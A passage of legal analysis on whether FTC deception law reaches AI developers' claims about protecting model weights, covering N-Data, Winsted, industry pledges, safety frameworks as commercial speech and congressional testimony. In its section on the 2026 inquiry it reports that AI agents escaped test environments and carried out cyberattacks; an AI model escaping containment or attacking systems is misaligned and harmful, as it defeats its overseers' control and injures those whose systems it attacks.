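The FTC's fullest argument about whether large companies can be consumers arose from a dispute over computer networking. In 1994 National Semiconductor wanted the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, to adopt its method for making old and new network equipment work together. The company promised in a letter to license the technology to anyone for a one-time fee of $1,000. The IEEE included the method in its Fast Ethernet standard, which soon dominated the market.

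The patents later passed to Vertical Networks, which told the IEEE in 2002 that new terms replaced the old promise. They then passed to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a company owned by Vertical's former patent lawyer. According to the FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2008), N-Data refused to license the technology for $1,000 and threatened to sue companies that would not pay far more. The FTC (2008) voted 3–2 to bring a complaint and accept a settlement in which N-Data agreed to offer the original terms before enforcing the patents.

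The N-Data case offers less support for enforcing a security pledge than it first appears to. A technology company made a promise to a technical body, not to shoppers, and its successor, N-Data, abandoned it. The FTC charged N-Data with an unfair method of competition and an unfair practice, not with deception, and stated that merely breaching an earlier commitment would not be enough. The deciding fact was that manufacturers had built the technology into their equipment and could no longer remove it. When a developer drops a security pledge, its customers can usually switch to another model with some effort or expense.

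N-Data is more useful on who counts as a consumer. The companies facing its demands included many large computer manufacturers. In the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the FTC majority found "no basis" in Section 5 for excluding buyers because they were large and sophisticated. It added that the investigation had not shown that all the affected companies were large and sophisticated. In its analysis, the FTC pointed out that businesses "clearly do consume goods and services" and cited two 1962 appeals court decisions about deception of business clients.

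FTC Chairman Majoras disagreed in *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras* (2008). She accepted that the FTC protects small businesses, churches and non-profits, but argued that it does so because they often lack the money or experience to defend themselves against fraud, and because some of their owners, volunteers and clergy had personally guaranteed the contracts. She cited the case against IFC as an example. She argued that large computer manufacturers were so different that they clearly fell outside this protection, even without a precise dividing line.

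She also doubted that N-Data had injured anyone. Nobody claimed that National had deceived the IEEE in 1994. No company had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until after Vertical changed the terms, and only one had ever paid materially more. She thought most users evidently preferred to infringe the patents and risk a small award of damages. They could also have avoided any injury. The IEEE knew that patent owners sometimes revised their promises, yet it published Vertical's new letter without objecting. Any manufacturer could have signed a binding contract with National while the offer was open.

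The majority relied on an earlier case against Orkin, a pest control company that raised fees it had promised never to raise. Majoras replied that Orkin had written contracts with more than 200,000 customers, who had every reason to think those contracts were binding. She also thought the majority's competition theory lacked a clear limit. Companies often invest based on another company's promise, and she feared the FTC could end up policing ordinary contract disputes.

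Kovacic (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, also argued that if every company is a consumer, almost any violation of competition law is an unfair practice too, and the separate ban on unfair competition becomes superfluous. He warned that many state courts follow FTC decisions when they interpret their own consumer laws. Some of those laws let private parties sue for triple damages, so a broad theory adopted in a settlement could lead to expensive lawsuits that the FTC never intended. He suspected that the majority had examined its theory less strictly because N-Data had already said it would not contest the case.

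The majority's argument is stronger on deception. Majoras was interpreting the limit on unfairness, where Congress used the word "consumers" and required an injury they could not reasonably avoid. Congress put no such words in the ban on deception. The judgment against Corpay also weighs against a rule that excludes large customers, though small firms made up most of its market and the court could have reached the same result for them alone.

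Her practical point still has some force, because the FTC protects consumers who act reasonably. A global bank that relied on one vague sentence about "industry-leading" security, without asking the developer anything, might not meet that standard. The bank can't inspect the servers that hold the weights, but it can demand a written guarantee, which would let it sue for breach of contract without the FTC's help.

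### Governments as buyers

Government agencies also buy AI services, and some have more reason than any company to care about stolen weights. A defence ministry might refuse to build on a model that an enemy could copy and study for weaknesses. A false claim about weight security could therefore affect a very large purchase.

Little legal authority addresses whether the FTC Act protects an agency in this position. The cases against IFC, Schein and Corpay concerned private buyers. Cole's reasoning extends fairly easily to agencies, because an agency that pays for a service is a consumer in the dictionary sense, and nothing in the ban on deception excludes it. Majoras's reasoning weighs against protecting agencies, because a national government can write security requirements into its contracts and send inspectors, and in the United States it can use the False Claims Act to recover money from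 contractors who lie to get paid. A court would probably count an agency as a consumer if the question came before it, but the FTC would have little reason to make this its test case.

Whether the FTC Act protects a government agency would depend on whether the agency is acting as a buyer. A developer's claim could affect a purchase if a department read it while choosing a chatbot for its staff, but officials in the same department who read it while drafting regulations would not be making a decision about a product.

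### Claims passed on by someone else

Many people use AI models through another company's product and never deal with the developer. Suppose a developer makes a misleading claim to a software company whose engineers understand what the claim leaves out. The software company then repeats the claim to its customers, who don't realize anything is missing.

In 1922, the Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer could be liable for labels that misled the public but not the shops it supplied. The Winsted Hosiery Company sold underwear to shops in boxes labelled "Natural Wool", "Australian Wool" and "Natural Merino", though some of the garments were only ten percent wool. The company argued that it deceived none of its customers because the trade knew what the labels meant. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. Brandeis, writing for the Court, found that the labels still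 misled a substantial part of the public, and that the manufacturer had given shops "an unlawful instrument" for selling dishonest goods.

An AI developer might use a defence like Winsted's. Security specialists know that "ASL-3" security is not meant to stop the most capable state hackers, much as wool merchants knew that "Merino" could mean wool mixed with cotton. That defence would protect the developer if only specialists saw the claim, but it would be a poor one if the developer gave a reseller a slide reading "ASL-3 security protects the model from theft" to show to small businesses.

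The case has limits as a precedent for deception. The Court decided it under the ban on unfair competition, sixteen years before Congress outlawed deceptive practices as such, and much of the reasoning concerned honest manufacturers who lost sales. The misleading words were also Winsted's own, and Brandeis stressed that the deception came mainly from the labels, not from shopkeepers' lies. If a developer published an accurate statement with its exclusions, and a reseller cut the exclusions without the developer's knowledge, the FTC would have a much better case against the reseller than against the developer.

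The claim also has to reach someone who is choosing a product. In Winsted's case, shops passed the labels on to people who bought underwear. When a newspaper repeats a developer's claim, the claim may still affect a consumer's choice if the reader is deciding whether to subscribe to the developer's product, but not if the reader only wants to follow the news.

### The bystander

Suppose a developer falsely claims that no foreign government could steal its model's weights. A foreign intelligence service steals them, removes the model's safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The shutdown delays a patient's operation, which causes her serious harm. She has never used a chatbot, but she once read the developer's claim in a newspaper and believed it.

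Her injury is far worse than any suffered by the buyers of Corpay's fuel cards, but the developer almost certainly did not deceive her within the meaning of Section 5. She made no decision about its product because of the claim. If she had known the truth, she might have written to her representative in Congress or voted differently, but the FTC's test concerns only her conduct as a consumer.

The argument for including her starts from the text. The ban on deception doesn't mention consumers, Congress extended it in 1975 to practices affecting commerce, and an attack on a hospital certainly affects commerce. Cole also noted that the Act lets courts redress injury to consumers "or others", but that provision concerns remedies after a violation and doesn't establish that deceiving a non-consumer is a violation. The courts' test is also narrower than the text. Cole even listed a consumer's reasonable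 and detrimental reliance as an element, which is stricter than the FTC's own position.

In practice, the lawyer's reading would also make the FTC a general regulator of corporate honesty. Companies make statements to voters, neighbours, journalists and job applicants about almost everything they do, and the FTC could treat any false one that affected commerce as deceptive, no matter who believed it or for what purpose. Congress might want such a regulator, but that is a lot to read into a single sentence of the Act.

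The lawyer might instead argue that the patient was a potential customer. Nearly every adult could subscribe to a chatbot, and the FTC can act before anyone buys. This argument works if the security claim was likely to affect people's decisions about subscribing. But the Act then protects those people as shoppers, so the attack on the hospital doesn't help prove deception.

The Schein case comes closest to helping her. Dentists bought the software, but their patients, who had bought nothing from Schein, faced identity theft if the protection failed. The FTC described the danger to patients at length but based its case on what dentists would have done if they had known the truth.

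A danger to people who aren't customers can support a deception case if customers care about it. The FTC doesn't require consumers' preferences to be selfish or sensible. If enough subscribers would leave a developer because its carelessness endangered strangers, a false claim about its security would be material to them.

But dentists had strong reasons to care about the risk to their patients, because they had legal duties to protect the records and might have had to notify patients of a breach. Chatbot subscribers have no comparable duty to a hospital patient they don't know. That patient's injury fits more naturally under the ban on unfair practices.

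The table sets out how far the ban on deception protects each audience.

| Audience | Choice a false claim could affect | Protection against deception | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subscribers and free users | Whether to use a chatbot, which one, and for what | Yes | The 1983 statement by the FTC |
| Small businesses and non-profits, including API customers | Which model to buy or build on, and what precautions to add | Yes | Cole; Rosenbaum; the Schein complaint by the FTC |
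| Large companies | The same choices, plus what guarantees to demand | Probably | The N-Data majority at the FTC; against, Majoras and Kovacic on unfairness |
| Government agencies as buyers | Which model to procure | Probably, but untested | None directly; by extension from Cole |
| Customers of a reseller | Whether to buy the reseller's product | Yes, if the developer's own words mislead them | Brandeis, on unfair competition |
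| Bystanders who buy and use nothing | None | Almost certainly not | The 1983 statement and the Schein complaint, both by the FTC |

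## Frameworks and joint pledges as statements to consumers

Subscribers and business customers count as consumers, but AI companies seldom write about model weights mainly for them. The companies publish safety frameworks largely for researchers and officials, and have made joint pledges at the White House and an international summit. Neither the frameworks nor the pledges look like advertisements.

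That alone doesn't exempt them from FTC enforcement, because a representation can appear in any kind of document. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies. But under the First Amendment, the FTC can punish misleading speech only if it is commercial, meaning roughly that it promotes a sale. The claim must also be likely to reach people who are choosing a product.

### Promises outside advertisements

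In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. Campaigners and some members of Congress welcomed them as a first step but wanted enforceable rules. Four days later, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could already enforce the commitments. In its view, the FTC can act whenever a company breaks a promise to consumers, whether it made the promise in a privacy policy, terms of service, a blog post or a public forum.

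Kelley Drye's best precedents concern Safe Harbor, a former program for companies that moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. A company joined by certifying to the US Commerce Department that it followed certain privacy principles, and it usually announced this in its privacy policy. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC still brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or its successor, Privacy Shield. In 2014 it approved settlements with 14 companies at once.

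The FTC has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over what it had told users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and one of the charges concerned its claim to follow such a code. (The FTC could seek a penalty that large because Google was already under an order from an earlier case.)

These cases show that a voluntary pledge can be deceptive. No law required the companies to join Safe Harbor, but when they told customers they complied with it, they made a factual claim that the FTC could check.

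The FTC's privacy and Safe Harbor cases are weaker precedents for pledges about weights. A privacy policy tells customers what a company does with their own data, and the company posts it where they sign up. Safe Harbor membership was also easy to verify by checking whether a company had a current certification. Kelley Drye conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left "wiggle room" in the 2023 commitments. It cited the promises to test models and to report their capabilities and limitations to users as ones the FTC could enforce immediately, but neither is about theft. It also admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to rule on the agency's position.

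The FTC's January 2024 warning to AI companies applies to promises made to customers, wherever they appear, but it doesn't turn a promise to a government into a promise to customers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the FTC telling companies to honour their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That phrase alone would cover a pledge made at the White House, but the full sentence is about commitments "to customers". The FTC's examples were promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces, all places where people choose a product or sign up for one.

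### What the joint pledges promise about weights

Governments have arranged three major joint pledges by AI companies since 2023, and two of them deal directly with model weights. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the company hasn't published the weights, so the promise covers models already sold as chatbots.

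In May 2024, sixteen companies repeated that promise at an AI summit in Seoul. They also committed to publishing safety frameworks that explain how they would keep severe risks within limits, including by securing unreleased model weights. Several companies wrote their frameworks to meet this commitment.

The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text that says companies should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other people's systems. Mascellino does not mention preventing theft of the models.

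| Pledge | Signatories | Promises about weights |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards; limit access to people whose jobs require it; store weights securely |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (original signatories) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | Invest in the same kinds of safeguards; publish a framework that covers security controls for weights |
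| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None in Mascellino's account |

A promise to "invest" in security is almost impossible to break, because nearly any spending satisfies it. A breach of the 2023 promise to limit access would be easier to prove. If a signatory let its whole engineering staff copy the model weights, the FTC could prove it from the company's access records. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is also easy to check, but even a poor framework would satisfy it.

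Who published a statement also matters. The full 2023 commitments appeared on the White House website, and the Biden administration's pages came down when Trump took office in January 2025. The FTC can treat a framework that stays on a developer's website as a claim about current policy, but it can hardly do the same with a page the government posted and later removed.

The FTC would have a stronger case if it relied on the companies' own announcements. As Kelley Drye pointed out, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each wrote about the 2023 commitments on their own sites, and Microsoft added further commitments of its own, including some on cybersecurity. A customer might well read such a post while choosing a supplier. If a company signed but told its customers nothing, the FTC would have to rely on press coverage to show that the pledge had reached them.

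When reporters asked whether the 2026 Accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The Accord's legal force would matter in a lawsuit to enforce it, but a deception case is about whether a company told its customers the truth. If a signatory's sales staff told a bank that an outside auditor had checked the company's controls under the Accord, when the company had never hired one, the statement would be false even if the Accord had no legal force.

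### When a framework is commercial speech

The First Amendment would give AI companies a stronger defence. The government may ban misleading commercial speech but has far less power over false statements in public debate. The FTC wrote in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) that it traditionally decides whether speech is commercial using factors from its 1988 decision against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

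In 1985 Reynolds paid newspapers and magazines to run a piece headed "Of cigarettes and science". It discussed a large government-funded study of heart disease and suggested that the evidence against smoking was still inconclusive. The piece promoted no particular brand and read like an opinion column. An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because he considered the piece protected speech, but the Commission reversed him and sent the case back.

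The Commission looked at whether a text promotes demand for a product, refers to a specific product and describes its attributes, including effects on health. It also considered how the company published the text and whether the company had an economic motive. No single factor is decisive.

Safety frameworks only partly fit these factors. Companies have an economic motive for publishing them, because large customers ask about security before they buy. Some of the documents also refer to specific products. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported which of its models had ASL-3 protection. But the frameworks are not paid advertisements and do not invite anyone to buy anything, and much of their text concerns dangers to the public. It is also debatable whether the security of the weights is an attribute of the product, since a chatbot gives the same answers however well its developer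 guards the servers.

The FTC would reply that plenty of commercial speech doesn't look like advertising. In its 2016 statement, it described a bookseller who mailed an advertisement made to look like a review torn from a magazine, with a handwritten-looking note attached that read "Try this. It works!", and supplement sellers who presented their website as an independent scientific resource. But these sellers were hiding a sales pitch, whereas a safety framework is more or less what it appears to be, so the cases show only that an informative format is no defence.

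A 1983 Supreme Court decision is a closer comparison. Youngs, a company that made condoms, wanted to mail pamphlets about venereal disease and family planning. One of them discussed condoms in general and identified the company only at the end. The Court classed the pamphlets as commercial speech even though they dealt with important public issues. But the pamphlets recommended using the kind of product Youngs sold. A developer that describes how it guards its weights isn't recommending that people use chatbots, although it may well be trying to persuade a cautious customer to choose its chatbot.

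The Supreme Court of California decided a case even closer to this problem in 2002. Critics had accused Nike of using sweatshops, and the company had answered in press releases and in letters to university presidents and athletics directors. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation. The court held 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was a seller describing its own operations to an audience that included likely buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled.

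That reasoning fits safety frameworks fairly well. Nike's customers couldn't inspect its factories, just as an AI company's customers can't inspect its servers, and in both cases the harm falls mainly on other people. But the ruling came from a state court applying state law, and a federal court could easily side with the three dissenters.

The FTC's position on less formal statements is unsettled. The *Opinion of the Commission* by Ohlhausen (2013) addressed an appeal by POM Wonderful, which a judge had found liable for false or misleading claims about its pomegranate products. FTC lawyers had also challenged four media interviews. According to Tushnet (2013), in *No dice. Precedent*, one of the owners had shared recipes and marketing ideas on two television shows and promoted her book in *Newsweek*, and another executive had discussed pomegranate juice on a business channel. The judge ruled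 that the interviews were not advertisements. The Commission did not adopt that ruling, but it set the interviews aside because it found too little evidence to use them. Tushnet stressed that the FTC's authority covers deceptive commercial speech in general, not only advertisements.

POM therefore left open whether an interview can be commercial speech. The FTC has sometimes assumed that it can. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Pressures Press Interactions, Defies Commercial Speech Doctrine* criticises the agency for treating media appearances by sellers of green coffee products as commercial speech. The firm also accuses the FTC of ignoring the rule for speech whose commercial and fully protected parts are "inextricably intertwined". The Supreme Court applied that rule to charities' appeals for donations and protected them as a whole.

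An AI developer could make the same argument, since frameworks combine factual claims about security with opinions about how the industry should manage risk. The argument would probably fail because the two are easy to separate. Anthropic, for example, could have published its list of ten controls without the surrounding policy discussion. The FTC would be wise to challenge one factual sentence instead of the framework as a whole. The FTC also has a better case against a framework than against an interview, because the company chooses every word and can leave the text online for months.

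### The expert readership

Even if a framework is commercial speech, it may not reach consumers. A developer could argue that only researchers, officials and journalists read a hundred-page risk report. Ordinary subscribers probably don't read such reports, so the FTC would struggle to show that one alone was likely to mislead them.

The argument is much weaker for corporate customers, whose security officers may well read a framework before their company chooses a product. Anthropic introduces its roadmap as something customers should be aware of, so it can hardly claim that it expected no customers to read it.

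A company might have a stronger argument in its reasons for writing the document. Some appeals courts ask whether a company made a claim to induce people to buy. A developer could answer that it published its framework to keep the Seoul pledge or, as OpenAI did with its governance framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That is good evidence that the original purpose wasn't sales, but it is no longer a good answer once the company uses the document to sell something.

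### A link from a launch or sales page

A link can bring a framework into a sales message, but how far it does so depends on the words around it. A link in the footer of a developer's website does little, because the company hasn't given customers a reason to open the framework or suggested that it should influence their choice.

Suppose instead that a developer launches a model with a post that reads "protected by our highest security standard" and links that phrase to its framework. The post promotes a specific product and offers security as a reason to choose it, so it is commercial speech by almost any test. The FTC would read the framework to determine what "highest security standard" means. If the framework lists two-person approval for access to model weights and the company has abandoned that control, the launch post is misleading as well.

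The link does much less to protect the company. If the sales page reads "Our models are safe from theft" and the exclusion for state hackers appears only in the framework, many customers will read the claim and never click through to the exclusion. MediaPost reported that the FTC warned AI companies in January 2024 not to put key disclosures behind hyperlinks or in fine print. A company that links to its framework may therefore take on responsibility for the claims in it without getting much benefit from the qualifications. The qualifications would count for more with a bank's security department, because the FTC would expect it to read the linked document before signing a large contract.

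The connection is even clearer when a salesperson attaches the framework to an email answering a client's security questions, because the company has then given the document to an identifiable buyer to win a sale. If the buyer keeps the email, the FTC would not need to argue at length about who was likely to see the framework.

Companies may respond to this risk by keeping their frameworks away from their sales pages. That would leave customers less informed, but a false framework would also be less likely to affect what they buy.

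### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would give marketing a much larger role in AI cases. The policy targets companies that secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological goals. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC argued that AI companies had for years presented their products, explicitly or implicitly, as tools that try to give the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. A company that secretly gave priority to another goal would therefore deceive customers who relied on that impression. Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception.

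The FTC quoted marketing that was not very specific, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". If it can find a claim about how companies train their models in slogans like these, it could try the same method on security. It could start with Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", which it also quoted. But a reader would probably take "secure" to mean that the model behaves safely or keeps conversations private. Very few would think of thieves copying the model's weights, so the FTC would need a more explicit statement from somewhere else, such as a linked framework.

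Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objected that the FTC was ignoring its own rules. He considered many of the slogans puffery. He wrote that if the FTC believed customers found a definite claim in them, it needed surveys or other evidence for each company and each claim, instead of attributing one implied promise to the whole industry. The FTC had cited evidence that over 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replied that this may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they think the developers were aiming for. He also thought the FTC should prove that the implied claim mattered to customers, not presume it.

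These objections would be serious in a case based on the word "secure". They would not help a company that had published a false list of controls, because Sayyed accepts that the normal test applies to express claims that someone can prove false. His examples include the FTC's cases against companies that said their AI could replace a lawyer or detect weapons.

Three advocacy groups went further and asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, argued that the policy violated the First Amendment by having the government judge which answers are accurate. They asked readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must change their editorial choices or print a prominent disclaimer. They also argued that the FTC lacked the authority to override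 state AI laws, and that a vague policy would let officials pressure companies without bringing a case.

The groups also noticed a weakness in how the FTC used the marketing. xAI promoted its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking" companion, while Anthropic emphasised safety along with accuracy and security. The groups saw these as different promises, made to compete for different customers. The same problem would arise if the FTC tried to infer an industry-wide promise about model weights, since Anthropic publicly excludes attackers that another developer may not mention.

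The groups' objections are much less useful to a company accused of lying about its security. The groups expressly accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' "security representations" and marketing claims. A statement about who can copy a model's weights concerns the company's own conduct, so the FTC could punish a false one without judging anything a chatbot said. But the groups also describe the proper scope of Section 5 as claims made to consumers about what a product can do, so a developer could still argue that its framework isn't addressed to consumers and that server security isn't something the product does.

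*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) called the FTC's premise about what companies had told users "contestable". The firm expected the FTC to answer First Amendment objections by saying that it was targeting misleading commercial statements, which have no constitutional protection. That answer works for a slogan on a sales page, but the FTC would still have to prove that a framework is commercial speech.

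The FTC voted 2–0 to publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law, so a court could reject the FTC's reading of the slogans.

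### The 2026 inquiry

According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the risks that AI companies' technology might pose to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

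On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

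An agency that suspected deception would ask for this combination so that it could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. But the FTC can use a demand to look for violations before it has decided that any occurred. It may also be considering whether the companies' conduct was unfair rather than deceptive.

Break-ins by AI agents, not model thefts, prompted the inquiry, and nothing in Curi's account shows that the FTC is interested in model weights. But a broad request for records about safeguards could bring in documents about weight security. If an engineer had warned in an internal message that a published control wasn't working, the FTC would now have a way to obtain that message. It would still need to show that customers were likely to see the claim about the control and care about it.

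The FTC then went beyond documents and, on 26 October, demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to an agency spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies also received demands, but the spokesperson did not name them. No complaint appears to have followed by early December.

Some critics doubt that the FTC will choose its targets fairly. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, told ABC News that people should take reports of the administration's investigations with "a huge grain of salt", because the current chair had said that Trump decides what the agency does. In July, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF had complained that the FTC took no action against xAI after episodes in which Grok's answers appeared to have been manipulated, while the administration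 was openly hostile to Anthropic. The worry about who will face a case is reasonable, but it is not much of a defence for a company that did mislead its customers.

If the FTC brings a complaint, the exhibits will reveal more about its legal theory than the press release. A complaint that quoted only advertisements and sales pages would be a fairly ordinary deception case. If the FTC quoted a safety framework that the company had never used in its marketing, it would be asking a court to accept that publishing a document can be enough to address consumers.

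## Testimony and policy submissions

AI companies also describe their security in executives' testimony to Congress and in policy staff's responses to agencies' requests for comment. Some of these statements are quite specific about model weights, but few customers read them, and the First Amendment gives lobbying protection that it does not give advertising.

### What companies have told the government

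The most detailed example is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls", regularly hired outsiders to test them, and had built controls to "prevent and monitor for model and data exfiltration". He also wrote that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except its partner Microsoft. This last claim is as easy to check as any of Anthropic's ten controls, because it depends only on whether a third company had a copy.

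Sam Altman asked for regulation, suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability (The Washington Times, 2023). Two years later, he told senators that requiring the government's prior approval for models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). He was free to change his mind about policy, and doing so did not deceive any customers.

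In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advised the White House on its planned AI Action Plan, and both mentioned model weights without saying how well they guarded their own. Anthropic (2025), writing on 6 March, warned that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage US export controls on chips, because the thief would obtain what the denied computing power would have produced. The company asked the government to help "substantially enhance security protocols at frontier AI laboratories" through measures such as sharing threat intelligence, speeding up security clearances and developing standards for keeping weights encrypted even while a model runs. If anything, a reader would infer from this request that the laboratories' security was not yet good enough.

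OpenAI's submission followed a week later. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, listed "model weight security" among the requirements that the government could impose on data centres in allied countries. He also asked for classified threat intelligence and for protection from state laws on frontier model security, citing as an example California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed the year before. These requests contained no information for customers about OpenAI's own servers.

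### An audience that isn't buying

A senator who hears that a company guards its model weights well may decide that the country doesn't need a new law, but that decision isn't about a product. The FTC would have to show that the claim was also likely to reach customers and affect what they did.

Testimony also looks less like commercial speech than a safety framework does. Altman's Senate statement comes closest to advertising where it lists satisfied customers. Morgan Stanley's advisers used GPT-4 to search the firm's research, and Stripe used it to help detect fraud. This list would be ordinary promotion on a sales page, but in the Senate it supported an argument that the technology was worth having and that Congress should regulate it carefully.

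The distinction is less clear when the government is also a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee about Claude Gov, a set of models the company had built for national security agencies (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He asked Congress to make it easier for agencies to buy directly from AI companies. That is fairly close to a sales pitch, although on model weights he asked only for export restrictions and made no claim about Anthropic's defences. If a witness in his position lied about weight security and a defence official chose a supplier because of it, the FTC could try to treat the official's department, but not the committee, as a misled buyer.

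### How far the right to petition protects a lie

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s, a company is generally not liable under antitrust law for asking the government to act, even if that harms its competitors. In the first case, railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and their publicity firm passed off its material as the views of independent citizens and civic groups. The Court considered the deception unethical but "legally irrelevant", because it read the antitrust laws as regulating business, not politics.

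The FTC considered the limits of that protection in 2004 in a case against Unocal, an oil company. Muris sets out the allegations in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*. In 1991, California's Air Resources Board was writing rules for cleaner gasoline. Unocal gave the board its emissions research and wrote that the data was now "non-proprietary", without mentioning that it had applied for a patent based on the same research. The board adopted rules that substantially overlapped with Unocal's patent claims. Refiners spent billions of dollars converting their plants, and Unocal then demanded royalties, which a jury in one patent case set at 5.75 cents a gallon.

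An FTC administrative law judge dismissed most of the complaint because he thought the doctrine protected Unocal's dealings with the board. The Commission reversed him 5–0. The FTC summarised the ruling as holding that false petitioning loses its protection "only in limited circumstances". In the Commission's examples, the company had to have lied deliberately, outside the political arena, about something others could verify. The lie also had to be central to the outcome, and the FTC had to be able to prove and remedy its effect without undermining the agency the company had deceived.

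The gasoline rules seemed to fit because the board had limited discretion, expected companies to tell it the truth and needed them to supply facts. Muris cited an older case in which natural gas producers allegedly gave a Texas regulator false forecasts of demand to get it to cut their competitors' quotas. The appeals court reasoned that if the regulator had acted on false facts, it was not really the one making the decision.

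A congressional hearing on AI differs greatly from such a proceeding because Congress can pass any law it likes or none, and it also hears from a company's rivals and critics. The White House had similar freedom when it asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan. The FTC would also struggle to show that a false statement had been central to the outcome. Congress never adopted the licensing system that Altman proposed, so even a lie in his testimony would not have led to a licensing system.

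An application for a security approval would fit better. Clark's testimony mentions FedRAMP, the programme through which the federal government approves cloud services for its agencies. If a developer lied in a FedRAMP application about who could copy its weights, officials would apply fixed criteria to facts they largely had to take from the developer, much as the California board did.

*Unocal* is a limited precedent for a deception case, however. It concerned competition, and the FTC assumed the allegations were true to decide whether the case could proceed. It never ruled on the facts because it settled the case in 2005, when Chevron bought Unocal. Muris also left open whether petitioning gets less protection under the FTC Act than under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. The FTC's lawyers had argued that the FTC Act should exempt only petitioning that the Constitution protects.

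That argument could matter a great deal for testimony. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed a libel suit over letters to the President, and held that the Constitution does not protect intentional or reckless falsehoods in a petition. If the lawyers were right, a company that knowingly lied to Congress might have no immunity under Section 5. A company that made an honest mistake probably would still be immune, so the FTC would have to prove what the company knew. It doesn't normally have to prove that in a deception case. It would also still have to show that the testimony was likely to mislead consumers.

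### Lawsuits over testimony to Congress

At least one group has used a consumer protection law to challenge statements made to Congress. In April 2021 Muslim Advocates, a civil rights organisation, sued Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, alleging that they had falsely told Congress that Facebook removes content that breaks its rules once it learns of it. According to Mother Jones' *Facebook Makes an Awkward Legal Argument in Dispute With Muslim Advocacy Group* (2021), the complaint contrasted these promises, some of them made in sworn testimony, with numerous instances in which Facebook learned of anti-Muslim content and left it up.

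Muslim Advocates alleged in a brief that Facebook's leaders testified as they did both to avoid regulation and to "stop consumers from dumping Facebook" after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. The second motive would connect the testimony to consumers. It is plausible for Zuckerberg's appearances in April 2018, which many users followed because they were worried about their own accounts. It would be much harder to argue that OpenAI's customers were following a written paragraph about exfiltration controls.

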